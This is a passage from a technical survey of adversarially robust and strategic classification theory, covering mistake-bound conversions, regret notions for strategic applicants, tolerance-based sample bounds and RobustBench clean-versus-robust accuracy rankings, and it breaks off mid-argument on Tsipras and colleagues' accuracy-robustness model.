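The output makes no robust errors on the sample, but a predictor could achieve that by memorising it. CycleRobust does better because its output depends on very few examples. Let k be the mistake bound, so the learner failed on at most k of the m examples. Running the procedure on those alone gives the same predictor, and removing any of the others changes nothing. The bound follows from these facts:

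- Split the sample into 2k blocks of equal size. The examples on which the learner failed lie in at most k blocks, so some choice of k blocks determines the predictor.
- The predictor is robustly correct on the other k blocks, which hold m/2 examples.
- For any fixed choice of blocks, those m/2 examples are independent of the predictor. If its robust error rate exceeds ε, it gets all of them right with probability at most e^(−εm/2).
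- There are fewer than 4ᵏ ways to choose k blocks out of 2k, so the chance that any choice misleads us is below 4ᵏ·e^(−εm/2).

Setting this chance equal to δ and allowing for blocks of unequal size gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ 2/(m − 2k) · (k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

The earlier tolerance example has a limit of six mistakes, so k = 6. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a robust error rate of at most about 2.3%, after at most 7,000 oracle calls. A more general argument, which does not use the fact that unused examples can be removed, would give an upper bound of 4.5%.

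For thresholds, the direct method above has a better limit of 0.37% and needs no tolerance. The conversion is useful because it works for any class with a mistake bound and needs no description of the attack. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for a robust error rate of ε, whatever the perturbation sets are.

The procedure resembles adversarial training, the common practice of attacking a neural network during training and teaching it the correct labels for the inputs that fooled it. But the proof relies on a finite mistake bound and a perfect attacker. As of 2021, Montasser and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee that adversarial training leads to robustness on new examples.

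### How many attacks can succeed?

An online learner can also keep learning after deployment. In a second model from the 2021 paper, random clean examples arrive one at a time, and an attacker who knows the current predictor tries to perturb each one so that the predictor mislabels it. After a successful attack, the learner sees the perturbed input and its true label, and updates the predictor.

If some predictor in the class classifies every perturbed input correctly, at most d attacks in total succeed against the Standard Optimal Algorithm, because its mistake bound also holds on perturbed inputs. The bound holds however strong the attacker is, even if the attacker changes methods or uses perturbations that nobody foresaw.

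However, this bound does not show that the current predictor is robust, because an attacker can delay attacks that would succeed. The model also assumes that someone notices each successful attack and supplies the right label.

The lower bound uses the threshold dimension, the largest number c of thresholds that a class contains. More exactly, there must be c inputs in a row and c predictors that each switch labels at a different place in the row. For any class, some attacker can achieve at least ½·log₂(c − 1) successful attacks on any learner. The construction works like this:

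- The only clean inputs are the two ends of the row, one with label 0 and the other with label 1.
- A secret threshold divides the row. The attacker may move each end to any point on its own side of the threshold.
- A robust predictor must therefore agree with the secret threshold along the whole row, and each attack reveals little about where the threshold is.

More clean data would not help, because the learner already knows both clean inputs. For a class of 1,025 thresholds, the lower bound is 5 attacks and the upper bound is 10. The gap can be much larger for other classes, because the best general guarantee is that the threshold dimension is at least log₂ d, rounded down. If d is a million, this guarantees only 19 thresholds and about two successful attacks, while the upper bound is a million.

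The same construction gives the same lower bound on calls to a perfect attack oracle. The threshold dimension is infinite on [0,1], so no fixed number of calls lets a learner with only the oracle learn thresholds for every perturbation set, but a learner that knows the radius can learn them from a few hundred examples. Montasser and colleagues conclude that the classes that are robustly learnable with only a perfect attack oracle are exactly the online learnable ones.

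### Imperfect attackers and imperfect comparators

Perfect attackers rarely exist in practice, because finding the worst perturbation is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets, and standard attack programs can miss errors. Montasser and colleagues therefore run the online learner against an imperfect attacker and output a predictor once enough attacks in a row have failed against it.

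Suppose the learner's mistake bound is six, so it uses at most seven predictors. A predictor that the attacker can fool on more than 1% of examples has less than a 0.8% chance of withstanding 495 attacks in a row. With 3,465 examples, at least one of the seven must withstand that many, and we can then be at least 95% confident that the attacker fools that predictor on at most 1% of new examples. This holds only for the attacker used in training, since a stronger one may find errors that the first always missed.

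| What the learner can use | What it can guarantee | Which classes |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation sets themselves | Low robust error rate | Finite VC dimension |
| A perfect attack oracle | Low robust error rate | Finite Littlestone dimension |
| An imperfect attacker | Few errors against that attacker | Finite Littlestone dimension |
| Attacks after deployment | At most d successful attacks in total | Finite Littlestone dimension |

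With a perfect oracle, the number of examples need not depend on the Littlestone dimension. A second algorithm runs CycleRobust on many small subsamples and combines the results by majority vote. It needs on the order of vc·vc*² examples, up to logarithmic factors, but the number of oracle calls is d times a factor exponential in vc²·vc*². If vc and vc* are both 3, this factor is about 2^81, even without constants and logarithms.

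All these guarantees assume that some predictor in the class makes no robust errors. When none does, a weighted majority vote over experts like those of Ben-David and colleagues has a robust error rate of at most twice the best in the class, plus ε. If the best predictor has a robust error rate of 5%, the guarantee is about 10%. The 2021 paper also removes the factor of two by searching for the largest part of the sample on which some predictor is robustly correct. This requires trying every subset of the sample, and a sample of 100 examples has about 10^30 subsets.

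### What tolerance saves

When the learner knows the perturbation sets, the main drawback of the 2019 method is that the number of examples it needs may grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Scoring the comparator at the larger radius (1+α)γ, which is called tolerance, removes this exponential dependence.

Ashtiani and colleagues first analysed perturb-and-smooth, a simple method that practitioners already used. The learner adds random perturbations to the training inputs, trains an ordinary non-robust learner on them, and then labels each new input by a majority vote over nearby points. This method can fail without tolerance, but tolerance makes it work whenever some comparator has zero robust error. The number of examples it then needs grows exponentially with the dimension n of the input space.

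Both facts follow from comparing the volumes of two balls. Suppose the majority vote is wrong at some z within γ of x. Then the underlying predictor is wrong on at least half of the ball of radius αγ around z, which lies inside the ball of radius (1+α)γ around x. So the predictor mislabels at least a fraction ½·(α/(1+α))ⁿ of the larger ball. Random perturbations will eventually land in a region of that size, but the fraction shrinks quickly as n grows. At α = 0.5 and n = 10, it is about 1 in 118,000.

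*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* keeps the vote but changes the training. Its learner picks the predictor in the class with the fewest robust errors on the sample at the larger radius, then smooths that predictor. Training against the worst point in each ball finds small mislabelled regions without relying on chance, so the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 118,000 instead of 118,000 itself. A second version trains only against the points of a grid that lie in each larger ball, then gives every input the label of its nearest grid point.

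The third route is the conversion described above. Montasser and colleagues run CycleRobust with Halving on a cover at scale αγ in a corollary of their 2025 result on the perturbed benchmark. The mistake bound from the previous section, vc·log₂(e|C|/vc), replaces k in the formula.

The table compares how many examples are needed for an excess robust error rate of ε, leaving out constants and terms that depend on the confidence level. For Ashtiani and colleagues, n is the doubling dimension, which measures how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball.

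| Method | Examples | Needs a perfect comparator? | Input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues, perturb-and-smooth | vc·(1+1/α)^O(n)/ε | Yes | Finite doubling dimension |
| Ashtiani and colleagues, compression | n·vc·log(1+1/α)/ε² | No | Finite doubling dimension |
| *Simplifying*, smoothing | vc·(log vc + n·log(1+1/α))/ε | Yes | n coordinates, Euclidean balls |
| *Simplifying*, grid | vc·n·(log(1+1/α) + log n)/ε² | No | n coordinates |
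| Montasser and colleagues (2025) | vc·log(\|C\|/vc)/ε | Yes | Finite cover at scale αγ |

The number of examples the grid method needs scales with 1/ε if some comparator is perfect, and with 1/ε² otherwise. A standard reduction extends the 2025 corollary to imperfect comparators, but the number of examples it needs then scales with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

The corollary makes the weakest assumption about the input space, but its bound depends on γ as well as α. For inputs in [0,1] and α = 0.5, ln(1+1/α) is 1.1 at every radius γ, while the logarithm of the covering number grows from 4.6 at γ = 0.01 to 13.8 at γ = 0.000001. The other bounds are therefore better when perturbations are tiny compared with the input space.

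A larger example is the class of linear classifiers on ten coordinates between 0 and 1, where the adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.01 and α = 0.5. The cover has 10^20 points and the VC dimension is 11, so the mistake bound is 708. The formula then shows that about 41,000 examples are enough for a robust error rate of 5% with 95% confidence. That is a realistic amount of data, but Halving would have to keep track of up to 10^213 labellings. The other methods rely on finding the predictor with the fewest errors on a sample, which can also be hard to compute.

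Even with tolerance, a learner may have to output a predictor from outside the class. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* proves this for a class of VC dimension 1 when the perturbation sets are balls in Euclidean space. The paper calls its own learners "almost proper" because they output a predictor from the class with a slightly altered boundary.

The same paper shows how to use fewer labels when unlabelled inputs are plentiful. The learner lists the labellings of the unlabelled inputs that some predictor can produce robustly, keeps one predictor for each, and uses the labelled examples to choose among them. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed then depends on the largest number of points that the class can robustly label in every possible way, which is never larger than the VC dimension and can be much smaller.

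### Local queries

In all of these results, a perturbed input keeps the label of the clean one. Gourdeau and colleagues instead use the perturbed input's own true label, the exact-in-the-ball convention. Random examples alone are rarely enough under this convention, so Gourdeau and colleagues also let the learner make queries.

A membership query asks for the true label of one input, and an equivalence query asks whether a predictor agrees with the true rule everywhere. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* recounts that earlier work limited membership queries to points near the training examples. A local equivalence query asks whether a predictor agrees with the true rule within distance λ of a training example. If not, the learner receives an input on which the two differ.

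The result depends on how the query radius λ compares with the adversary's radius ρ. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* proves that if λ is smaller than ρ, a wide variety of classes cannot be robustly learned under every distribution, however many queries the learner makes. For example, suppose the first six bits of every clean input are equal, and the true rule is the majority of either bits 1 to 3 or bits 4 to 6. If the learner can flip at most one bit of a clean input in each query, both rules give the same answer to every query. An adversary that can flip two bits can make the rules disagree, so any predictor has a robust error rate of at least 1/2 under one rule or the other.

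If λ equals ρ, the learner can search exactly the region that the adversary can attack, which makes online learning useful again. Each counterexample counts as a mistake for an online learner, so a finite mistake bound limits how many counterexamples it can receive before its predictor is robustly correct on the whole sample. For finite classes, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class.

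A learner for monotone conjunctions on 20 bits, for example, begins with the rule that requires all 20 bits to be 1. Each counterexample removes at least one bit that the true rule does not need, so the learner sees at most 20 counterexamples. The class has 2^20 rules, and about 1,690 examples are enough for a robust error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. This takes at most about 35,000 queries, and each update is trivial to compute.

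The thesis also adapts Winnow to linear classifiers on discrete inputs. On continuous inputs, the number of examples can be limited, but limiting the number of queries is difficult. With thresholds, for example, the counterexamples can keep bisecting an interval forever unless the adversary has limited precision.

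## If people change their inputs in response to the classifier, which inputs should the comparator face?

A loan applicant who knows how a lender scores applications may open or close credit cards to get a better score. The adversary in the earlier games wanted the learner to err, but the applicant only wants the loan. Strategic classification studies learning from people who change their inputs in this way. Each round goes like this:

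1. The learner announces a classifier hₜ.
2. A person arrives with original features xₜ and a true label yₜ, which is 1 if they would repay and 0 if not. If hₜ rejects xₜ but accepts some input within the person's reach, they move to such an input. Otherwise they stay at xₜ.
3. The learner sees the input that the person presents, and the label. It has made a mistake if hₜ gives that input the wrong label.

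Changing an input does not change the person's label. For example, opening an extra credit card does not make anyone more likely to repay a loan. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) lets each person move their input by up to a distance δ. Other work uses a manipulation graph, which connects each input to the inputs a person can change it to.

### Two kinds of regret

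Let rₜ(h) be the input that the person in round t would present to the classifier h. The learner's mistakes are always counted on rₜ(hₜ), but there are two ways to score a comparator h. External regret uses the inputs that the learner actually received:

External regret = Σₜ 1[hₜ(rₜ(hₜ)) ≠ yₜ] − min over h of Σₜ 1[h(rₜ(hₜ)) ≠ yₜ]

Stackelberg regret, named after an economist who studied games in which one player commits first, uses the inputs that people would have presented to h itself:

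Stackelberg regret = Σₜ 1[hₜ(rₜ(hₜ)) ≠ yₜ] − min over h of Σₜ 1[h(rₜ(h)) ≠ yₜ]

Suppose the four points from earlier are credit scores. The applicants at 0.20 and 0.47 would not repay, those at 0.52 and 0.90 would, and each can raise their score by up to 0.05. If the learner uses a threshold of 0.5, the applicant at 0.47 raises their score to 0.50 and gets the loan, so the learner makes one mistake.

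The lender received the inputs 0.20, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90. The threshold 0.51 makes no mistakes on these inputs, so external regret is 1. But if the lender had announced 0.51, the applicant at 0.47 would have moved to 0.51 instead of 0.50, and the lender would still have made the mistake. Stackelberg regret is also 1, but its best comparator is a threshold such as 0.55, which the applicant at 0.47 cannot reach and the one at 0.52 can. The lender would have avoided the mistake by using that threshold.

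### How this differs from worst-case perturbations

Call it a strategic error when h mislabels the input that the person would present to h. Here are three thresholds on the same four points, with a radius of 0.05:

| Threshold | Clean errors | Strategic errors | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An applicant with label 0 wants to be accepted, which would be an error, so they choose inputs as a worst-case adversary would. The classifier's strategic and robust errors on these applicants are therefore the same. An applicant with label 1 also wants to be accepted, but accepting them is correct. The classifier makes a strategic error on them only if it rejects every input they can reach, but a robust error if it rejects even one. A predictor never has more strategic errors than robust ones, so the Stackelberg benchmark is at most OPT_pert.

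The perturbed benchmark is a Stackelberg benchmark, with an adversary in place of the applicants, because each comparator faces the perturbations that are worst for it. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues prove that Stackelberg regret is at most external regret whenever every response is the worst one for the announced classifier. Low external regret then guarantees low Stackelberg regret, which is why an ordinary learner could compete with OPT_pert on perturbed inputs in the robust game. If every response is the best one for the announced classifier, the inequality is reversed. (The paper's verbal summaries of these two results reverse the implications, but the inequalities are correct.) A lender faces applicants who respond in both ways, so neither inequality need hold.

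### Why a learner may have to choose

Chen and colleagues prove that the two goals can conflict completely. In their example, applicants have two features, x₁ and x₂, and can move by up to 0.1. The learner has only two classifiers:

- h accepts if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.
- h′ accepts if 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.25 ≥ 0.

Each round draws one of four types of applicant at random. The table shows the input each type presents if applicants who change their inputs make the smallest change that gets them accepted.

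| Original features | Share | Label | Presented to h | Presented to h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.50) | 5% | 0 | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.42, 0.46) |
| (0.60, 0.60) | 15% | 0 | unchanged | (0.62, 0.56) |
| (0.80, 0.90) | 5% | 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| (0.65, 0.30) | 75% | 1 | (0.675, 0.325) | unchanged |

When the learner plays h, it wrongly accepts both types with label 0, so its expected loss is 0.20 per round. When it plays h′, it makes the same mistakes and also rejects the applicants at (0.80, 0.90), who are too far from the boundary to reach it, so its expected loss is 0.25.

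External regret also depends on each classifier's loss on the inputs that applicants present when they face the other classifier. Applicants at (0.65, 0.30) have no reason to move when they face h′, but h rejects them there. Together with the 15% that h wrongly accepts, these rejections give h a loss of 0.90, although most of these applicants would have moved if they had faced h. On the inputs presented to h, h′ errs only on the 5% at (0.80, 0.90).

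| Classifier being scored | On inputs presented to h | On inputs presented to h′ |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| h′ | 0.05 | 0.25 |

External regret compares the classifiers within a column, and h′ has the lower loss in both columns. Stackelberg regret compares the losses on the diagonal, where h has the lower loss (0.20 versus 0.25).

Now suppose the learner plays h in a share q of the T rounds. Its expected loss is 0.20qT + 0.25(1 − q)T. The best comparator for external regret is h′, with a loss of 0.05qT + 0.25(1 − q)T. The best comparator for Stackelberg regret is h, with a loss of 0.20T. Subtracting gives

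external regret = 0.15qT and Stackelberg regret = 0.05(1 − q)T.

Stackelberg regret is sublinear only if q approaches 1, in which case external regret approaches 0.15T. External regret is sublinear only if q approaches 0, in which case Stackelberg regret approaches 0.05T. Over 10,000 rounds, always playing h gives an external regret of 1,500 and a Stackelberg regret of 0, while always playing h′ gives an external regret of 0 and a Stackelberg regret of 500.

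The full proof has the right constants but incorrectly states 0.15T and 0.05T as lower bounds. The formulas above show that the regrets approach these values from below, but this error does not affect the conclusion. The proof also considers only learners that play one classifier in nearly every round. The formulas cover all the others too. For example, a learner that mixes the two classifiers in fixed proportions has linear regret of both kinds.

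The conflict depends on the learner having only these two classifiers. If it could use any linear classifier, it could accept when 4x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.25. Both types with label 1 score 2.3. Applicants at (0.60, 0.60) score 1.8 and can add at most about 0.41 by changing their inputs, so they fall short, and those at (0.40, 0.50) are further away. This classifier makes no mistakes, so both regrets are 0. The theorem shows that the two kinds of regret can be incompatible, but it doesn't show that they usually are.

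### Why Halving can fail forever

Ordinary learners update on the inputs they receive, so they can fail even when some predictor is perfect. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) shows this with a star-shaped graph. A person at the centre can move to any of 1,024 outer points, and each of 1,024 predictors accepts a different outer point and nothing else.

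Suppose every applicant starts at the centre and has label 1. Each predictor, used alone, would be right, because the applicant would move to the point that predictor accepts. But Halving follows the majority, which rejects every point, so the applicant stays at the centre and is wrongly rejected. Since every predictor would have been right, Halving removes none of them and makes the same mistake in every round.

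External regret does not reveal this failure. All 1,024 predictors reject the centre, so each is also wrong in every round on the inputs received. After 10,000 rounds, Halving's external regret is 0 and its Stackelberg regret is 10,000.

The remedy of Ahmadi and colleagues is to accept more readily. If each person has at most k possible changes, their learner accepts a point whenever at least 1/(k + 2) of the remaining predictors do. Every mistake then removes at least that share:

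- After a wrong acceptance, the learner removes every predictor that accepts the presented point. A perfect predictor would have rejected everything within the person's reach, so it survives.
- After a wrong rejection, the learner knows that the person did not move. Fewer than 1/(k + 2) of the predictors accept any given one of the k + 1 points open to this person, so at least 1/(k + 2) of them reject all of these points, and the learner removes those.

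The number of mistakes is therefore at most (k + 2)·ln|H|. With ten possible changes and 1,024 predictors, this bound is 83, compared with 10 for Halving when inputs can't change. Some dependence on k is unavoidable, since on the star an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least k − 1 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at most one predictor.

### What seeing the original features is worth

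The learner does much better if it sees a person's original features before it chooses a classifier. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, give the example of customers who state their income when they ask about mortgage rates. Their reduction turns any ordinary online learner with mistake bound M into a strategic one:

1. Start with one copy of the ordinary learner, with weight 1.
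2. When a person arrives, find the total weight of the copies that accept at least one point within the person's reach. If it is at least half, accept the person's original input and nothing else. Otherwise reject everything.
3. After a wrong acceptance, take each copy that accepted a reachable point, tell it that this point has label 0, and halve its weight.
4. After a wrong rejection, some reachable point should have had label 1, but the learner does not know which. Replace each copy that rejected them all with up to k + 1 new ones, each told that a different reachable point has label 1. Together they get half of the old copy's weight.

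Each mistake reduces the total weight by at least a quarter. One copy always receives correct information, so it is updated at most M times and keeps a weight of at least (2(k + 1))^(−M). The total weight can't fall below this copy's weight, so there are at most 4M·ln(2(k + 1)) mistakes. If the ordinary learner is the Standard Optimal Algorithm, M is the Littlestone dimension (Ldim), and the bound is of order Ldim·log k. Cohen and colleagues also show that some classes require a number of mistakes of this order.

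A deterministic learner can be forced to make Ldim·(k − 1) mistakes if it sees the original features only after choosing a classifier, or never sees them. For Ldim = 10 and k = 1,000, some classes force at least 9,990 mistakes in this setting, while the reduction makes at most 304 when the learner sees the features before choosing.

### The strategic Littlestone dimension

Bounds in terms of k can be far too loose. If everyone can move to any input, k may be infinite, but the problem is easy. A classifier that accepts at least one input accepts everyone, so the first label shows whether to accept everyone or no one.

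Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, give an exact measure for learners that see only the presented inputs. The measure is the depth of the deepest mistake tree that the class shatters, as in the ordinary theory, but the tree has more branches. A node with the input x has one branch for a wrong rejection at x, and one for a wrong acceptance at each point v that a person at x could present.

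The two kinds of branch restrict the predictors differently. A rejected person has not moved, so after a wrong rejection at x, a consistent predictor must accept some point within reach of x. A wrongly accepted person may have come from elsewhere, so a predictor is consistent if, for at least one possible starting point, it accepts nothing within reach.

When some predictor is perfect, the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner equals the depth of the deepest shattered tree. The learner that achieves this bound keeps all consistent predictors and accepts a point exactly when wrongly accepting it would reduce the depth of the deepest tree they shatter. Wrongly rejecting a point must also reduce that depth, by the same tree-joining argument as for the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

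The strategic Littlestone dimension is 1 in the example where everyone can move anywhere. But thresholds on [0,1] remain unlearnable when applicants can add 0.05 to their scores. A threshold θ accepts an applicant with score x exactly when x + 0.05 ≥ θ, so an adversary can bisect as before, using x + 0.05 in place of x.

### Randomised learners

In ordinary online learning, a randomised learner hides its random choice until the adversary has fixed the label. When people respond strategically, the learner can do better by revealing its choice before they respond. Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) show that if people respond only to the probabilities of acceptance, every learner has linear regret on some sequences. If people see the chosen classifier before responding, sublinear Stackelberg regret is possible, even though the adversary who selects the people knows the probabilities.

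Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, work out how much this helps. One of their learners sometimes accepts everyone, so nobody has a reason to change their features. The learner then sees the original features and can tell which predictors would have been wrong. In the other rounds, it uses a random predictor from those that remain.

Suppose a share s of the remaining predictors would err on the next person. A random choice errs with probability s, and a round of accepting everyone removes that same share s. A high risk of error therefore comes with a chance to learn quickly. If the learner accepts everyone with probability p, its expected number of mistakes is at most

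pT + ((1 − p)/p)·ln|H|.

For 1,024 predictors and 10,000 rounds, the best p is about 2.6%, and the bound is about 520 mistakes, however many changes people can make. Trying each predictor until it fails could lead to 1,023 mistakes. But the bound grows with √T, so this advantage disappears over enough rounds. For general classes, the corresponding bound is of order √(T·Ldim·log k). Hutton and colleagues prove that once T exceeds Ldim·k², some problems force every learner, randomised or not, to make order Ldim·k mistakes. With Ldim = 1 and k = 1,000, that threshold is a million rounds.

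When no predictor is perfect, randomisation helps in games of any length. Hutton and colleagues achieve Stackelberg regret of order √(T·log|H|), the same as in ordinary online learning, improving on the previous bound of order T^(3/4)·log^(1/4)(T|H|). For 1,024 predictors and a million rounds, leaving out constants, the new rate gives about 2,600 and the old one about 67,000. The improvement comes from also using the original features that each rejected person reveals.

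The learner can reach this rate only if it is allowed to accept everyone, even when no predictor in the class does so. The theory counts each resulting mistake as one error, but a lender would have to make loans to people who will not repay.

### What an evaluator must know

External regret can be computed from a record of the presented inputs, the learner's decisions and the true labels. This does not require knowing how people respond to the classifier, because every comparator is scored on the same inputs. The true labels are still hard to get, because a lender, for example, does not normally find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

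Computing Stackelberg regret also requires each person's original features and the set of inputs they could have reached. The comparator's error depends only on whether it accepts some input within the person's reach, so it does not matter exactly where they would have moved. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reports that most work assumes the learner knows what people gain from acceptance and what they give up by changing, but not their original features. The presented input and the label are not enough to recover those features.

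A record of presented inputs may therefore give only a range for Stackelberg regret. Suppose an applicant can raise their score by up to 0.05 and presents a score of 0.50 when the threshold is 0.50. Their original score was between 0.45 and 0.50, so the highest score they could have presented is between 0.50 and 0.55. Any threshold up to 0.50 would have accepted them and any above 0.55 would have rejected them, but we can't tell from the record whether a threshold in between would have accepted them.

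Chen and colleagues built a learner called Grinder on this kind of inference. It updates its estimates only for classifiers whose decision is certain. They tested it on simulated applicants because measuring performance requires the original features. When the learner could choose from a continuous range of classifiers, they still could not identify the best fixed one, so they reported total loss instead of regret.

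The evaluator also needs to know what people see. *Fundamental Bounds* and the other results above assume people know the current classifier. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who instead move to whichever reachable input has done best in the past. Multiplicative weights can then make an unlimited number of mistakes, even with only two predictors, one of them perfect, and at most two possible changes per person.

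If the evaluator doesn't know which changes people can make, they have to consider several response models, and the best comparator may differ between them. Cohen and colleagues show that a learner that sees the original features first can handle a finite list of candidate graphs with extra mistakes on the order of the logarithm of the list's length. If it sees the original and presented features only afterwards, a deterministic learner can be forced to make n − 1 mistakes when there are n predictors and n candidate graphs.

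Both definitions of regret also assume that labels stay fixed. Podimata distinguishes gaming from genuine improvement, as when a student studies harder to meet an admission threshold. If people improve, a different classifier would have led to different labels as well as different inputs, and the evaluator would have to estimate both.

Past decisions can also affect how easily people change their inputs later. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers a firm that does not know how its current classifier will affect the future cost of gaming. If the comparator had been used from the first round, people's costs might have been different by the hundredth, so scoring it would require modeling the whole history it would have produced.

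## Do trained models rank differently by clean and by robust accuracy?

Trained models often rank differently on the two measures. On the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, the model with the highest clean accuracy ranks eighth by robust accuracy, and the model with the highest robust accuracy ranks seventh by clean accuracy. These scores describe finished classifiers on a fixed set of test images, so regret does not apply to them.

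### How researchers report robust accuracy

A robust accuracy figure depends on the dataset, the norm, the radius and the attack. The norm measures a perturbation's size, and the radius limits it. The ℓ∞ norm lets the adversary change every pixel value by up to the radius, while the ℓ2 norm limits the straight-line length of the whole change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps.

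*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that fixes all four. Its main table uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The attack is AutoAttack, which runs four automated searches for a perturbation that makes the model err. Each search runs only on the images for which the earlier ones found no such perturbation. A model scores on an image only if it labels the clean image correctly and all four searches fail.

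### Attacks and certificates

An attack can miss errors because finding the worst perturbation is generally intractable, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

The bound can be loose. A 2021 model on the leaderboard scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once testers added perturbations found on a related model. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found as the "best known" figure.

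A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the cheapest kind. Suppose that moving the input changes the model's list of class scores by at most L times the distance moved, with both changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·L times that distance, so the prediction is constant within

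radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.4, this radius is about 0.35. It certifies the prediction at 72/255, or 0.28, but not at 108/255, or 0.42, where the model may still be robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and can certify, so it is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

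The two bounds place the robust accuracy of one small network on the leaderboard in a narrow range, 32.24% to 32.64%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Models that change places

The table gives figures from RobustBench as of April 2026, all for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. WideResNet is a common type of image network, and the numbers after it describe its depth and width. MeanSparse is a processing step added to a trained network, here the WideResNet-94-16 in the row above it.

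| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of two networks, 2024 | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

The ensemble ranks above the WideResNet-94-16 by clean accuracy but below it by robust accuracy. On 10,000 images, the ensemble makes 155 fewer clean errors and 565 more robust errors. Under the earlier split of robust errors, 2,717 of the ensemble's are boundary errors, compared with 1,997 of the WideResNet's. The standard model is the extreme case, with the second-highest clean accuracy in the table and zero measured robust accuracy.

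The choice of attack can also change the ranking. MeanSparse appears to improve the WideResNet-94-16's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but under a stronger attack the model does slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it.

The reversal is larger in RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100. One ensemble has 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy, while the most robust model has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

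The two rankings can also agree. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust models for ImageNet (1,000 classes) at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Their clean accuracies are 71.0%, 74.7%, 78.8% and 79.7%, and their AutoAttack accuracies rise in the same order, from 42.2% to 62.3%. A better network can improve both measures, so reversals are most likely between models of similar overall quality.

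### Changing the radius

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 five times. Each time they used adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, with a different ℓ∞ radius. They then tested every model at every radius:

| Training radius | Clean | Tested at 2/255 | Tested at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
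| 0 | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 76.80% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 43.10% |

At 8/255, the models rank in the reverse of their clean order. At 2/255, the ranking differs from both, and the model trained at that radius comes first. The attack was a single 20-step search, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so the small gaps at 2/255 are less reliable than the large ones at 8/255.

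Hou and Liu also built a single network that takes the test radius as an extra input and adjusts to it. The network scores 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% at 8/255. Because the radius input changes between the two tests, these scores belong to different predictors, and a user who doesn't know the radius can't have both.

Certified scores can change order in the same way. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compare their network with an older one, AOL, on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm. LipNeXt leads by 85.0% to 71.6% on clean images and by 58.8% to 56.4% in certified accuracy at radius 72/255, but trails by 43.3% to 49.0% at 108/255. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so LipNeXt could still have the higher true robust accuracy at 108/255.

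### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

The best-known argument that the conflict is unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

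With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. A predictor that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

If the adversary can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06, it can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that they all point to the wrong label. The accuracy of the averaging predictor then falls to about 0.1%. The other predictor keeps its 95% accuracy because it uses the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 can't alter its sign.

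Tsipras and colleagues proved that every predictor faces this conflict. If its clean error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ·p/(1 − p). The reason is that attacked inputs can look exactly like rare clean ones:

1. Let q be the probability that the predictor follows the strong feature when the weak features point the other way. Let r be the probability that it goes against both when they agree.
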